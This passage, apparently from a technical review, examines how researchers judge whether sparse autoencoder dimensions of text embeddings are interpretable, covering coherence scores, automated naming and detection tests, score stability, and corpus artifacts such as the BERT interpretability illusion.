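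Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, compared one older topic model with two based on neural networks. One of the neural models clearly did best on the standard coherence score, which measures how often a topic's top words occur near one another in a reference corpus. At least fifteen people then judged each topic in two ways. The same neural model did better when they looked for intruders, but the older model did better when they rated the topics directly. Across individual topics, the correlations between automatic scores and human judgements ranged from 0.17 to 0.48. Even with the best automatic score, about a fifth of the significant differences did not match a meaningful difference in the human judgements.

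Some of the disagreements came from patterns peculiar to the corpus. One topic from the *New York Times* included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "market" and "broker", which belong together because the newspaper prints property listings. Only 23% of the judges found the intruder. The score arguably fitted the corpus and the judges lacked the context, so human judgements aren't a perfect standard either.

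There is less evidence on scores for whole texts. Paulo and Belrose also tried an automatic score based on whether the texts that activate a dimension are closer to each other than to other texts in the space of a small sentence-embedding model. Across their 56 dimensions, this score correlated at 0.48 with human success at finding intruders, while a language model's success on the same intruder test correlated at 0.84. They suspect that the embedding model gives too little weight to the particular word that activates the dimension. This should matter less for sentence embeddings, where each dimension responds to the whole sentence, but it could still affect the score of a dimension that responds mainly to a single word.

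The advantage of an automatic score over human judges is that it can cover far more text. In the human evaluations that *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) uses for comparison, each person rated at most 20 samples per concept, whereas a program can compare thousands of active sentences on every dimension. The same paper cautions that coherence may not capture everything that makes an explanation readable.

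A small human study could test whether readers notice the gains that Trifonov and colleagues measured. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a suitable design for images. Three people see the 16 top-ranked images for each of two dimensions and decide which set's images look more alike and more focused on one thing, and the researchers count how often the majority agrees with the automatic score. Researchers could adapt this design to sentences by showing lists of ten captions instead, pairing dense dimensions with sparse ones at random, and counting how often readers prefer the sparse one.

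## Naming a dimension and predicting where it will be active

A high coherence score means that a dimension's top-ranked captions resemble one another, but it doesn't identify what they share. A name such as "things lying down" describes what they share and can be used to make predictions. For example, a caption about a sleeping dog should activate the dimension, and one about a parked car should not. Naming and testing thousands of dimensions by hand would take too long, so researchers use language models for both steps. They give one model texts on which a dimension is active, often alongside some on which it is zero, and the model writes a short name. They give another model only the name and some new texts, and it predicts which of them activate the dimension.

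### Detection and fuzzing

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) defines two ways of scoring the predictions. In detection, the second model marks each whole text with a 1 or a 0. If the name is "the tight end position in American football", a line about the Patriots' tight end should get a 1, and a line about a music festival should get a 0. When half the texts are active, the share of correct answers can be the score, and guessing gives 50%. In fuzzing, some words in each text are highlighted, and the model judges whether they are the right ones. A line about football coaches with only the words "about" and "men" highlighted should get a 0.

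Fuzzing needs a value for every token. A sparse code of a pooled sentence vector gives each dimension a single value for the whole text, so only detection and its variants can be used on these codes.

The two scores can differ widely. In an autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 9B, one dimension was named for verbs that link a subject to additional information. The name scored 0.9 on fuzzing, where the scorer only had to recognise a highlighted "is", but 0.43 on detection, because almost any text contains such a verb. When people rated how well 81 names fitted particular texts, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing and 0.59 with detection. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found only a weak association across 90 autoencoders between detection scores and usefulness for changing a model's behaviour.

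### Six abstracts per dimension

O'Neill and colleagues used a graded form of detection on their autoencoders for embeddings of astrophysics and machine-learning abstracts. They gave GPT-4o the five abstracts with the highest values on a dimension and some random ones on which it was zero. They told it to list what the active abstracts had in common, remove anything that also appeared in the inactive ones, and name the dimension in one to eight words. Telling it to apply Occam's razor improved the results significantly.

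GPT-4o mini then read six abstracts one at a time, three active and three inactive, and gave its confidence that each would activate the dimension, from −1 to +1. The score is the correlation between these confidences and the truth, coded as +1 or −1. With three abstracts of each kind, it comes to

$$r = \frac{\bar c_{\text{active}} - \bar c_{\text{inactive}}}{2\,s_c}$$

where the numerator is the difference between the two average confidences and s_c is the standard deviation of all six. If the confidences are 0.9, 0.8 and −0.2 for the active abstracts and −0.9, −0.8 and −0.9 for the others, the averages are 0.5 and −0.87, s_c is 0.77, and r is 0.89, despite one wrong prediction. The correlation ignores constant shifts, so a model that gave 0.9 to every active abstract and 0.1 to every inactive one would score a perfect 1 while predicting activity for all six.

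The median correlation was between 0.85 and 0.98 for astrophysics, depending on the autoencoder, and between 0.65 and 0.71 for machine learning. It was higher for autoencoders with a smaller k and fewer dimensions. O'Neill and colleagues think this is probably because they learn coarser features, which are easier to name. They don't explain the gap between the two fields. Machine-learning abstracts may have more in common with each other, so that a random abstract on which a dimension is inactive is more likely to fit the dimension's name.

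Some of the names with correlations above 0.99 are ordinary topics, such as "Cosmic Microwave Background" and "X-ray reflection spectra". "Critique or refutation of theories" is more surprising, because its top three abstracts share neither a subject nor an obvious keyword. One title questions string theory's vacua, another reports no evidence of mass segregation in star clusters, and the third rules out a dark matter candidate.

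However, six abstracts provide very little evidence about any single dimension. Random guessing would get all six right once in 2⁶ = 64 tries. If the names for all 3,072 dimensions of the smallest autoencoder were worthless, about 48 would still get a perfect result, and about 336 would get at least five right. Even a good name, one that leads to the right prediction for 90% of abstracts, would get all six right only 53% of the time.

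The medians are much more reliable, because chance alone could not give half of all dimensions a correlation close to 1. A correlation of 0.98 practically requires all six predictions to be correct. If all names were equally good, half of the dimensions would reach that if the predictions were right for 89% of abstracts. An accuracy of 89% sounds less impressive than a correlation of 0.98, but it is still strong evidence that the typical astrophysics name has predictive value.

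For comparison, *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a protein model, uses 24 to 54 intruder trials per dimension. It counts a dimension as interpretable only if at least 50% of the answers are correct, whereas guessing would get 20% right on average. Even with 24 trials, guessing would reach 50% at most once in a thousand attempts.

A low score can also result from a weak predictor. O'Neill and colleagues tested different pairs of naming and predicting models on 50 dimensions. With GPT-3.5 as the predictor, scores were about equally low whether GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had written the names. They concluded that predicting activity is probably harder than naming.

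### Names without a prediction test

Shin and Kim named dimensions of their autoencoder for E5 embeddings of Wikipedia sentences, but they report no test of whether the names predict where the dimensions are active. Before naming, they kept only the dimensions whose atoms had a low average cosine similarity to the other atoms, because they expected these to represent distinct concepts.

This filter is weak. A near-duplicate with a cosine of 0.95 adds only about 0.00008 to an atom's average over the 12,287 other atoms, while the mean for the whole autoencoder is 0.041. A low average isn't a sign of meaning either, since random directions in 1,024 dimensions would average about 0.025.

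GPT-4o mini then read each dimension's top-ranked sentences (ten according to the text, twenty according to the printed prompt) and wrote a label of three or four words. It could also answer "Unlabelable", which is useful because a model that must always produce a label can find some theme in almost any ten sentences. But it was given no inactive sentences, so it could not check whether a label also fitted many of those. Shin and Kim report coherent labels for "the majority" of the dimensions that passed the filter, but give neither the percentage nor the number that passed.

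The examples they publish show how varied the patterns are:

| Name | Kind of pattern | One of the top-ranked sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Critical Reception of Media | topic | "Overall, reception of the album was positive." |
| Disaster Impact | topic | "Coastal areas were hardest hit." |
| The Ramones | particular entity | "All songs were written by the Ramones, except where noted." |
| Quotations and Citations | function in the text | "According to Mahatma Gandhi:" |
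| Reference to Number 21 | particular token | "There were 21 fatalities." |
| "There is" | phrase | "What else is there?" |

The dimension for the number 21 is also active for "His uniform number was 21", which has only the number in common with a death toll. The "Ajax" dimension similarly covers a football club, a ship and a Greek hero, and Shin and Kim label it polysemantic (having several meanings). It would probably still do very well on a detection test, because a predictor given the name "mentions of Ajax" would rarely be wrong. If all the top-ranked sentences had been about football, the name might have been "the football club Ajax", and a test on randomly chosen active sentences would have included sentences about ships, which that name doesn't cover. A detection test can therefore show that a name is too narrow, but a dimension with an accurate name may still combine unrelated meanings.

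### Readers who work from the names

Park, Kim and Ko had people use the names. They used the autoencoder that had done best on their intruder test, the one with k = 32 for the search model SimLM. GPT-4.1 mini had found the intruder in 86% of cases for this sparse code and 46% for SimLM's own 768 dimensions, a dense baseline given in an appendix. GPT-4.1 mini also wrote the names, from the 30 top-ranked passages on each dimension. Some names describe a word, like "Varied meanings of 'fall' across contexts". Another, "Seasonal identity and feminine name trends", joins two subjects, presumably because Summer and Autumn are also first names.

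In the first experiment, six graduate students in machine learning saw ten passages and the names of the dimensions active on one of them, with their strengths. They picked the right passage in 94% of 600 cases, where guessing gives 10%. Park, Kim and Ko had multiplied each strength by a factor that is large for rare dimensions:

$$\mathrm{idf}(i) = \log\frac{N}{1+n_i}$$

N is the number of passages and n_i is the number on which dimension i is active. For a passage about prices in the 1960s, this raised the strength of "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" from 0.90 to 5.80. It lowered the strength of "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" from 4.94 to 0.00, which means that dimension must be active on nearly every passage. The strengths therefore directed the students to rare, specific dimensions and away from vague ones.

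The result shows that the names together convey what a passage is about. It shows much less about whether each name is accurate, because the other nine passages were random. The one name that mentions 1960 would probably have been enough to pick out the passage about prices, even if several names further down the list had been wrong.

In the second experiment, the students saw a search query and two passages, each with its active dimensions, and predicted which passage SimLM had ranked higher. They were right in 90 to 94% of cases, depending on the type of pair, compared with 50% for guessing. With 200 pairs of each type, the differences between types could be due to chance.

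For many pairs, a student could have chosen the passage that answered the query better. In the informative pairs, SimLM had ranked an irrelevant passage among its top 1,000 and left out the relevant one. Choosing by relevance would give the wrong answer for these pairs, yet the students were right 92% of the time, so they must have used the dimensions. But they didn't need to understand the names. SimLM ranks passages by how similar their vectors are to the query's, so a passage that shares many strong dimensions with the query tends to rank high. A student could look for identical entries in the two lists and compare their strengths. Repeating the experiment with numbers such as "dimension 8327" in place of names would show how much the names contributed.

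### Top-ranked texts or the whole range

Paulo and colleagues tested whether names written from a dimension's top-ranked texts also fit texts where the dimension is only weakly active, using more than 500 dimensions inside language models. They scored every name on 100 active texts, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 random inactive ones. Names based on top-ranked texts wrongly matched fewer inactive texts, but they also missed more of the weakly active ones. Names based on texts from the whole range scored higher on average.

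For example, the naming model used one dimension's top-ranked texts to describe it as representing buffers, things that separate or protect, and this name got a detection score of 0.74. With texts from the whole range, the model added the words "buff" and "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the score rose to 0.93. The dimension therefore appears to respond largely to the spelling, although a reader would prefer the narrower name.

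Sampling the whole range can also produce a worse name. For another dimension, the top-ranked texts were clearly about food and leftovers, and a name based on them scored 0.89. A wider sample included weaker texts that obscured this pattern. It led to a vague name about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, hardly better than guessing.

Paulo and colleagues point out that a test would miss names that are too narrow if it also used only top-ranked texts. O'Neill and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing the three active abstracts in their test at random. But they still based each name on only five top-ranked abstracts, so some of their lower correlations may come from names that were too narrow for dimensions with a broader but clear meaning.

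### Random or closely related inactive texts

The choice of inactive texts matters at least as much. O'Neill and colleagues list "Gibbs Sampling and Variants" among the machine-learning names with a correlation above 0.99. Gibbs sampling is a method for drawing random samples from a complicated probability distribution. Judging by their titles, only one of the top three abstracts is about this method, while the others concern the "Gibbs algorithm" and the use of "Gibbs distributions" to prune neural networks. The dimension may respond to anything named after Gibbs. Three random machine-learning abstracts will hardly ever mention Gibbs, so they can't show whether the name is too narrow. A better test would use abstracts about closely related sampling methods, and active abstracts that mention Gibbs in other contexts.

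O'Neill and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how easy it can be to predict a dimension's activity when the test uses random texts. They took eight astrophysics dimensions related to machine learning and gave each the name of the most similar dimension in the machine-learning autoencoder. The correlation fell by only 0.07 on average, and most of the drop came from one dimension, "Automation and Machine Learning", which fell by 0.47 when renamed "Automation in computational processes". Few astrophysics abstracts are about machine learning, so almost any name that mentions it would separate the active abstracts from random ones. This could explain the small average drop, which O'Neill and colleagues take as evidence that the two autoencoders learned some of the same features.

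A test with equal numbers of active and inactive texts also doesn't show how often a name is wrong across the whole corpus. With k = 16 and 3,072 dimensions, the average dimension is active on about 1,400 of the 272,000 astrophysics abstracts. Suppose its name fits 90% of these and 2% of the others. The name then fits about 1,300 active abstracts and 5,400 inactive ones, so fewer than a fifth of the abstracts it fits activate the dimension. If the test used three random inactive abstracts, there would be a 94% chance that the name fit none of them and the test didn't reveal the problem.

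Hard negatives, texts that almost fit the name, reveal such errors more efficiently. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding them through dimensions with similar atoms. Shin and Kim's list has a suitable pair, "Critical Reception of Media" and "Music Critical Reception". Most random Wikipedia sentences fit neither name, so swapping the two might barely change the names' scores. Sentences about film reviews would show whether the word "music" belongs in the second name. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant share of names failed to distinguish between similar dimensions, so high scores against random texts probably overstate how precise the names are.

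### Texts that fit the name but leave the dimension at zero

Some dimensions stay at zero on many texts that seem to have the property they are named for. Detection rarely reveals this, because the experimenter picks the active texts from those where the dimension is already active and the inactive texts at random, and random texts seldom have the property. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured it directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 short texts that activated a dimension and asked for ten new ones of the same kind. The dimension's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it is active.

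GPT-4.1 mini did not receive a name for the dimension. In early trials, including one made the new texts less likely to activate it, apparently because some names were too general. Leaving the name out also prevents a bad name from making a good dimension look insensitive.

Tian and colleagues applied the method to an autoencoder with about a million dimensions for the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of the dimensions they examined, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Among these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Chance may explain some of the 82, since a dimension with a true sensitivity of 0.8 will be active on five or fewer of ten texts about 3% of the time, but it can't plausibly explain the 23.

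The new texts might have been poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues had people compare them with the originals without knowing which were which. Of 62 new texts that had failed to activate their dimension, the judges rated 79% as indistinguishable from the activating examples, compared with 83% of new texts that did activate it. The dimensions evidently failed to activate for some texts that people consider equivalent to the originals.

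The share of such dimensions is only about 6%, but it comes from a favourable selection. For autoencoders of this size, Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of dimensions because they activated too rarely to provide 15 examples or stopped activating when the texts were shortened. They also found that average sensitivity fell as autoencoders got wider.

A dimension can be zero on a sentence that fits its name. One possible cause is absorption, in which, for example, an "animal" dimension stays at zero on sentences about dogs. Another is that only the k strongest dimensions are kept. If k = 32, a dimension that matches the sentence but ranks 33rd in strength is set to zero. This should happen most often in texts that cover many subjects, such as abstracts. Recording the values before the cut would distinguish these near misses from texts to which the dimension doesn't respond at all.

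The sensitivity test would be easy to run on sentence embeddings, since one only has to embed the new sentences and encode the results. But a language model that imitates ten captions containing "laying" will probably use the word again, so one would also have to ask for captions without it.

Paulo and Belrose's intruder test also doesn't require a name for the dimension. Its intruders are texts that activate other dimensions. The test includes texts that activate the dimension only weakly, but it doesn't measure sensitivity, because every non-intruder text is one that activates the dimension.

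### How stable the scores are

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the naming and scoring procedure while changing one thing at a time. They used autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and measured stability by the intraclass correlation:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between dimensions}}{\text{variance between dimensions} + \text{variance within dimensions}}$$

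A value near 1 means that each dimension keeps its score when the conditions change, and a value near 0 means that the scores of a single dimension vary about as much as those of different dimensions. For detection, the results were:

| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of active texts | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Model that wrote the names | 0.75 | 0.85 |
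| Wording of the name | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The wording of a name and the model that wrote it mattered fairly little. But when only the random draw changed, more than four fifths of the variation in scores was between scores for the same dimension. The ten dimensions with the highest detection scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as chance would predict. Some of the instability between corpora may be legitimate, because Wikipedia has little text that would activate a dimension for programming code, but this doesn't explain the instability between random draws.

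Average scores were much steadier. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four corpora. Detection was also the most stable of the four scores that van der Ben and colleagues tested. Fuzzing was unreliable under every change, even though Paulo and colleagues found that it agreed best with human ratings. In all cases, the choice of texts, naming model and wording together accounted for more of the variation than the type of autoencoder, so small differences between autoencoders from different papers are hard to interpret.

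O'Neill and colleagues tested each name on only six abstracts, so their medians are again more reliable than the scores of single dimensions. They also used the single scores to choose dimensions for their search experiments, keeping only those with a correlation above 0.9, and some of those names will have passed by luck. If predictions from a name are right for 80% of abstracts, its measured accuracy on six has a standard error of 16 percentage points. On 200 texts, the number Paulo and colleagues used, the standard error would be about 3 points.

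## Telling a feature of the model from a pattern in the dataset

A dimension's name can predict its activity well on held-out texts and still describe only the corpus those texts came from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked sentences from four corpora on the same dimensions of ordinary dense embeddings. Many dimensions seemed to have a clear meaning in each corpus, but the meaning changed from one corpus to the next.

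### One dimension with three meanings

Their main example is dimension 221 of BERT's last layer, which they call neuron 221. The top-ranked questions from the website Quora are about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Anyone who saw only this list would probably name the dimension "song titles". The top-ranked sentences from Wikipedia begin with a date and report an event, such as talks about a football stadium in 2006 or an air battle in 1940. The top-ranked sentences from novels describe people taking things out of bags and pockets, such as a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

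Bolukbasi and colleagues used 624,712 sentences: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia sentences from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 from Wikipedia more broadly and 198,085 from novels. They used BERT without training it further, and represented each sentence by the 768 numbers that the last layer computes for a marker at the start of the sentence.

Annotators then looked at ten sentences at a time. These were the top ten on one dimension, the top ten on a random direction (ranked by dot product) or ten sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew the corpus but not which of these they were seeing. A pattern could be a topic, a word or a sentence structure, as long as at least three of the ten shared it. Two people judged each list:

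| Ten sentences | Lists | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Sentences that fit the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked on a dimension | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% | 6.8 |
| Top-ranked on a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% | 6.9 |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% | 5.1 |

The sentences that rank highest on one of BERT's dimensions clearly have more in common than random sentences do. But the sentences that rank highest along a random direction have just as much in common, so finding a pattern is no evidence that a dimension has a special role in the network.

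Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per dimension, whereas a dimension with one consistent meaning would have one. The counts for the separate corpora add up to 25, which suggests that each list was counted once, so the average probably comes from far fewer than 25 dimensions. The corpus also affects how easily a pattern appears. Both annotators found a pattern in all 14 dimension lists from Wikipedia, but in only three of the six from novels.

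### Why almost any direction produces a pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that the corpora fill separate regions of the embedding space. A linear classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy, using only its embedding. If two corpora fill separate regions, the sentences furthest along a given direction in one corpus are in a different part of the space from those in the other, and the two sets of sentences need not have anything in common.

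The values often differ too. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten values for every pair of corpora on every dimension, and the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, all ten sentences from one corpus scored higher than all ten from the other. The lower ten are the highest in their own corpus but may be ordinary for the dimension.

Models trained specifically to compare texts have the same problem. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them on newspaper articles, summaries of congressional bills and executive orders, which experts had sorted into 21 policy areas. When they grouped the embeddings into 21 clusters, the clusters partly followed the source of the text instead of its subject. Removing information about the source made the clusters match the policy areas better for every model. For example, when a multilingual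 version of E5 embedded bills and newspaper articles, purity (how far each cluster contains a single policy area) rose from 0.22 to 0.37.

Fan and colleagues suggest that training is the cause. These models learn to tell matching pairs of texts from non-matching ones, and the texts in a training batch often all come from one source. Training therefore does little to move a bill closer to a newspaper article on the same subject.

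Separate regions explain why the pattern changes between corpora, but not why there is a pattern at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the pattern itself to local coherence. Sentences that are close together in the full embedding space resemble one another and also tend to have similar values on any single direction.

A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that all embeddings have the same length and an average of zero. The values of two sentences on a random direction then have a correlation equal to the cosine between the sentences. In a corpus of 10,000 sentences whose values follow a bell curve, the top sentence is about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, and it takes about 3.1 to reach the top ten. The chance that another sentence is also in the top ten depends on its cosine with the top one:

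| Cosine with the top sentence | Expected value, in standard deviations | Chance of being in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 9% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% |

If a question about the meaning of a song happens to come first, other questions about songs are likely to follow, so a reader will see a pattern even if the direction was random.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing the similarities among the ten top-ranked sentences with the similarities between each of these sentences and its ten nearest neighbours in the full space. The two distributions overlapped more when annotators had found a pattern (0.026) than when they hadn't (0.010). The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0004), though not for either Wikipedia corpus alone. The test doesn't distinguish a purely local pattern from one that also follows a direction through the whole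 space. But a pattern that changes with the corpus can't be a property of the direction itself.

The remaining explanation is that people see patterns that aren't there. At least one annotator found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random lists. The number of patterns found per list also ranged from 0.56 for one annotator to 1.6 for another.

Unusual sentences add to the problem because they rank in the top ten on many dimensions. For Quora, the top-ten lists for the 768 dimensions have 7,680 places, filled by only 4,551 different sentences. A question about a line in a Dr. Dre song appears in 56 of the lists. The 1% of Quora sentences farthest on average from the others fill 48% of the places. A sentence far from the rest tends to have extreme values on many dimensions, so it reveals little about any one of them. The questions that appear most often contain quotation marks within quotation marks,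 like the song questions on dimension 221. However, outliers can't be the whole explanation, because the changing patterns remained when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most distant 1%, and even 10%, of the sentences.

### Trends that hold in every corpus

Some directions carry the same information everywhere. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of concept. A *global concept* becomes more common as one moves along a direction, wherever one starts. A *dataset-level concept* does so only in the region that one corpus occupies. A *local concept* is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which it increases.

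To look for global concepts, they divided each corpus into five equal groups by value on a dimension and counted how often a word occurred in each group. They did this for all 768 dimensions and for 915 words (strictly, tokens) that occur at least 100 times in every corpus. Five counts can come in 5! = 120 orders, and only two of these rise or fall all the way. By chance, a steady trend should therefore appear in

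$$\frac{2}{5!} = \frac{2}{120} \approx 1.7\%$$

of cases. In the single corpora, they found steady trends in 23 to 30% of cases. In all four corpora at once, the figure was 1.9%.

The 1.9% is well above chance. The chance level of 1.7% is for one corpus, and for four independent corpora it would be 1.7% to the fourth power, which is practically zero. A stricter comparison takes the observed trends in each corpus as given and assumes they are unrelated across corpora. About 0.06% of cases would then show a trend in the same direction in all four. The actual figure is about 1.6%, roughly 25 times higher, so BERT does have global directions.

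But only 6 to 8% of the steady trends in any one corpus appear in all four, so most trends are not global. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because a word that occurs 100 times averages only 20 occurrences per group, so random variation will hide some real trends.

The quotation mark has the most consistent trends, with a steady trend on 125 dimensions in all four corpora, followed by "can", "is", "are" and "was". These seem to reflect grammar and style more than the subjects one would expect from the top-ranked sentences, such as songs or battles. A person reading ten sentences would hardly notice that "is" is slightly more common than usual.

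These results all concern dense dimensions in a network that wasn't trained to compare sentences. The sparsity hypothesis doesn't predict that such dimensions have a single meaning, so the study isn't evidence against it. The study does show that a list of ten sentences can convincingly suggest a meaning for a dimension that has no consistent one.

Some of the same problems should apply to sparse codes. The values in a sparse autoencoder also start out as dot products with a direction, so similar sentences will still tend to rank together. But while a dense dimension always has ten top-ranked sentences, a sparse dimension can be zero on an entire corpus, which shows the experimenter that the corpus can't reveal what the dimension means. A TopK code as a whole doesn't have this advantage, because it normally has k nonzero values for every sentence, even if none of the atoms fits well.

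### How a corpus creates false features

The training corpus affects which dimensions a learned sparse code has, and the corpus searched afterwards affects what those dimensions seem to mean. Trifonov and colleagues used photo captions for both, from a collection with five captions for each photograph.

Suppose the caption with the highest value on a dimension describes a cat on a suitcase. The four other captions of the same photograph are among its closest neighbours, so they are likely to rank high too. Half of the top ten could then come from one photograph, and the list would look coherent even if the dimension had no meaning. Random pairs of captions almost never come from the same photograph, so this could account for part of the coherence that Trifonov and colleagues measured above the random level. It would also raise the scores of dense dimensions, but perhaps by less if sparse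 dimensions select narrower groups of captions. This effect is inferred rather than measured, and scoring the dimensions again with only one caption per photograph would show how large it is.

Templated sentences have a similar effect, even when no two are identical. One of the top-ranked sentences on Shin and Kim's "The Ramones" dimension is "All songs were written by the Ramones, except where noted." Articles about many other albums contain the same sentence with a different name in it. The dimension may respond to the band, the formula or both. Testing it on "All songs were written by Dolly Parton, except where noted" and "The Ramones flew to London in July" would help to separate these possibilities. Similarly, "Coastal areas were hardest hit" ranks near the top of the "Disaster Impact" dimension. Testing "Small shops were hardest hit by the tax" would help to show whether the dimension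 responds to the phrase when there is no disaster.

Repetition may also affect which atoms an autoencoder learns. Training reduces the reconstruction error across all texts, so an atom for a stock phrase in 500 articles can lower the total error more than an atom for an idea that appears in five.

Two corpora can share stock phrases. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, compared CURE, a collection of medical passages, with the texts used to fine-tune a medical embedding model. Only one of the 27,585 fine-tuning passages appeared in CURE word for word, but 715 shared a run of at least eight tokens with it. The shared runs were mostly hospital phrases about admitting and discharging patients. The most frequent, about a patient admitted to a hospital, occurred 134 times. A dimension that follows such a phrase would have the same top-ranked sentences in both collections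 and seem to have a stable meaning, so a second corpus of the same genre is a weak check.

If the training corpus mixes sources, the source may become a feature. For example, an autoencoder might be trained on the embeddings of congressional bills and senators' tweets. Since the embeddings form two groups, one dimension that separates them would reduce the reconstruction error for every bill. The bills with the highest values on this dimension might happen to be about veterans, and a language model asked to label it would then name it "veterans' benefits". No study discussed here has measured how often this happens.

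One could remove the source before training the autoencoder. Fan and colleagues do this for dense embeddings with a method called LEACE, which looks for the matrix P that changes the embeddings x as little as possible while removing every linear correlation with the source labels c:

$$\min_P\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Px - x\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(Px, c) = 0$$

After this step, no linear classifier can identify a text's source better than always guessing the most common one. In one multilingual search task, with language treated as the source, the share of texts whose counterpart in the other language ranked first rose from 18% to 83%. But if bills are about veterans more often than tweets are, removing the source will also remove some information about the subject. The method also needs labels for the source. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings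 Work?* (2026) examines whether one can infer substitutes for these labels from the embeddings alone.

Length can mislead in the same way. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators noted "very long sentences" and "sentence fragments" among the patterns for novels. If a corpus consists of long legal clauses and short headlines, a dimension that follows length will seem to be about law. In a corpus where all texts are about equally long, the same dimension would produce a different pattern, which annotators would not connect with length.

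### Sparse codes on text they were not trained on

Bouchacourt and Brison provide the most direct evidence on whether names transfer. They used the general-purpose model BGE to embed CURE, a dataset of 244,600 passages from the biomedical literature and 2,000 clinical questions. They then trained a TopK autoencoder with k = 64 to turn the 1,024-dimensional embeddings into sparse codes with 3,072 dimensions. Besides the reconstruction error, the training loss included a term that brings the code of a question closer to the codes of relevant passages.

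For each dimension, MedGemma, a small medical language model, read the five passages and five questions with the highest values, along with two passages where the dimension was zero, and wrote a topic, a short description and some keywords. Bouchacourt and Brison then used these descriptions, unchanged, to predict activity on other texts from CURE and on five medical corpora not used in training. They tested each dimension on up to three texts where it was among the 20 strongest and three where it was inactive. They excluded all passages from the articles used to write its description.

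The table shows the average correlation between the predictions and the truth. For comparison, it includes BGE's original dimensions and a dense code of the same size, trained with the same kind of loss:

| Corpus | Sparse code | Retrained dense code | Original dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE (source of the descriptions) | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| MIRIAD | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| R2MED Bioinformatics | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
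| R2MED Medical Sciences | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| NFCorpus | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| R2MED Biology | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

This is good evidence that descriptions of sparse dimensions carry over to new text in part, and that they predict better than descriptions of dense dimensions on every corpus. (An ordinary embedding has hardly any zeros, so "inactive" can't mean quite the same thing for the original dimensions, and that comparison is less exact.)

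The sparse code already has an advantage on CURE, however. On the new corpora, its correlations are 51 to 76% as high as on CURE, compared with 44 to 65% for the retrained dense code. Sparsity seems to make the descriptions better on CURE itself, while the proportion of the correlation lost on new text is only slightly smaller.

Similarity in genre to CURE doesn't fully explain which corpora have higher correlations. Like CURE, MIRIAD and NFCorpus come mostly from academic literature, while the three R2MED corpora combine questions from a web forum with web pages and medical Wikipedia articles. Yet NFCorpus has a lower correlation than two of the R2MED corpora.

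Even on CURE, 0.44 is low compared with the medians of at least 0.65 reported by O'Neill and colleagues. The predictor here is a much smaller model, and the test includes many texts on which the dimension is only moderately strong. On CURE, MedGemma gave an average probability of 0.45 when the dimension was among the five strongest for a text, but only 0.21 when it ranked between 16th and 20th. In a separate run that covered all 64 active dimensions, the average was 0.13 for the weakest and 0.06 for inactive dimensions. On NFCorpus, these figures were 0.14 and 0.11, so the descriptions hardly distinguished weak activity from none.

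In some of Bouchacourt and Brison's examples, a dimension may have a consistent meaning but a name that is too narrow because of the training corpus. A dimension named "pandemic impact" is active on the question "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?" and on a passage that answers it, though neither mentions a pandemic. Perhaps the dimension responds to the effect of anything on people's lives, and the passages in CURE with the highest values happened to be about COVID-19. Similarly, a dimension named "venous thromboembolism prevention", which refers to blood clots, is active on a question from NFCorpus about preventing aneurysms and appears to be active on a passage about preventing Alzheimer's disease, so "prevention" might be a better name.

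In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) started with a property, whether a question can be answered, and looked for single dimensions that predict it in autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2. They searched 131,000 dimensions using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of short passages with questions that the passage does or doesn't answer. The best dimensions were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD, compared with about 90% for a linear classifier trained on the model's dense vectors.

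The same dimensions gave mixed results on other datasets. Several did well on equations in which a variable might be undefined, but only a few did well on another set of reading questions or on questions about the ages of famous or invented actors. The dimensions did badly on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions. Combining several dimensions improved accuracy on SQuAD but not on the other datasets.

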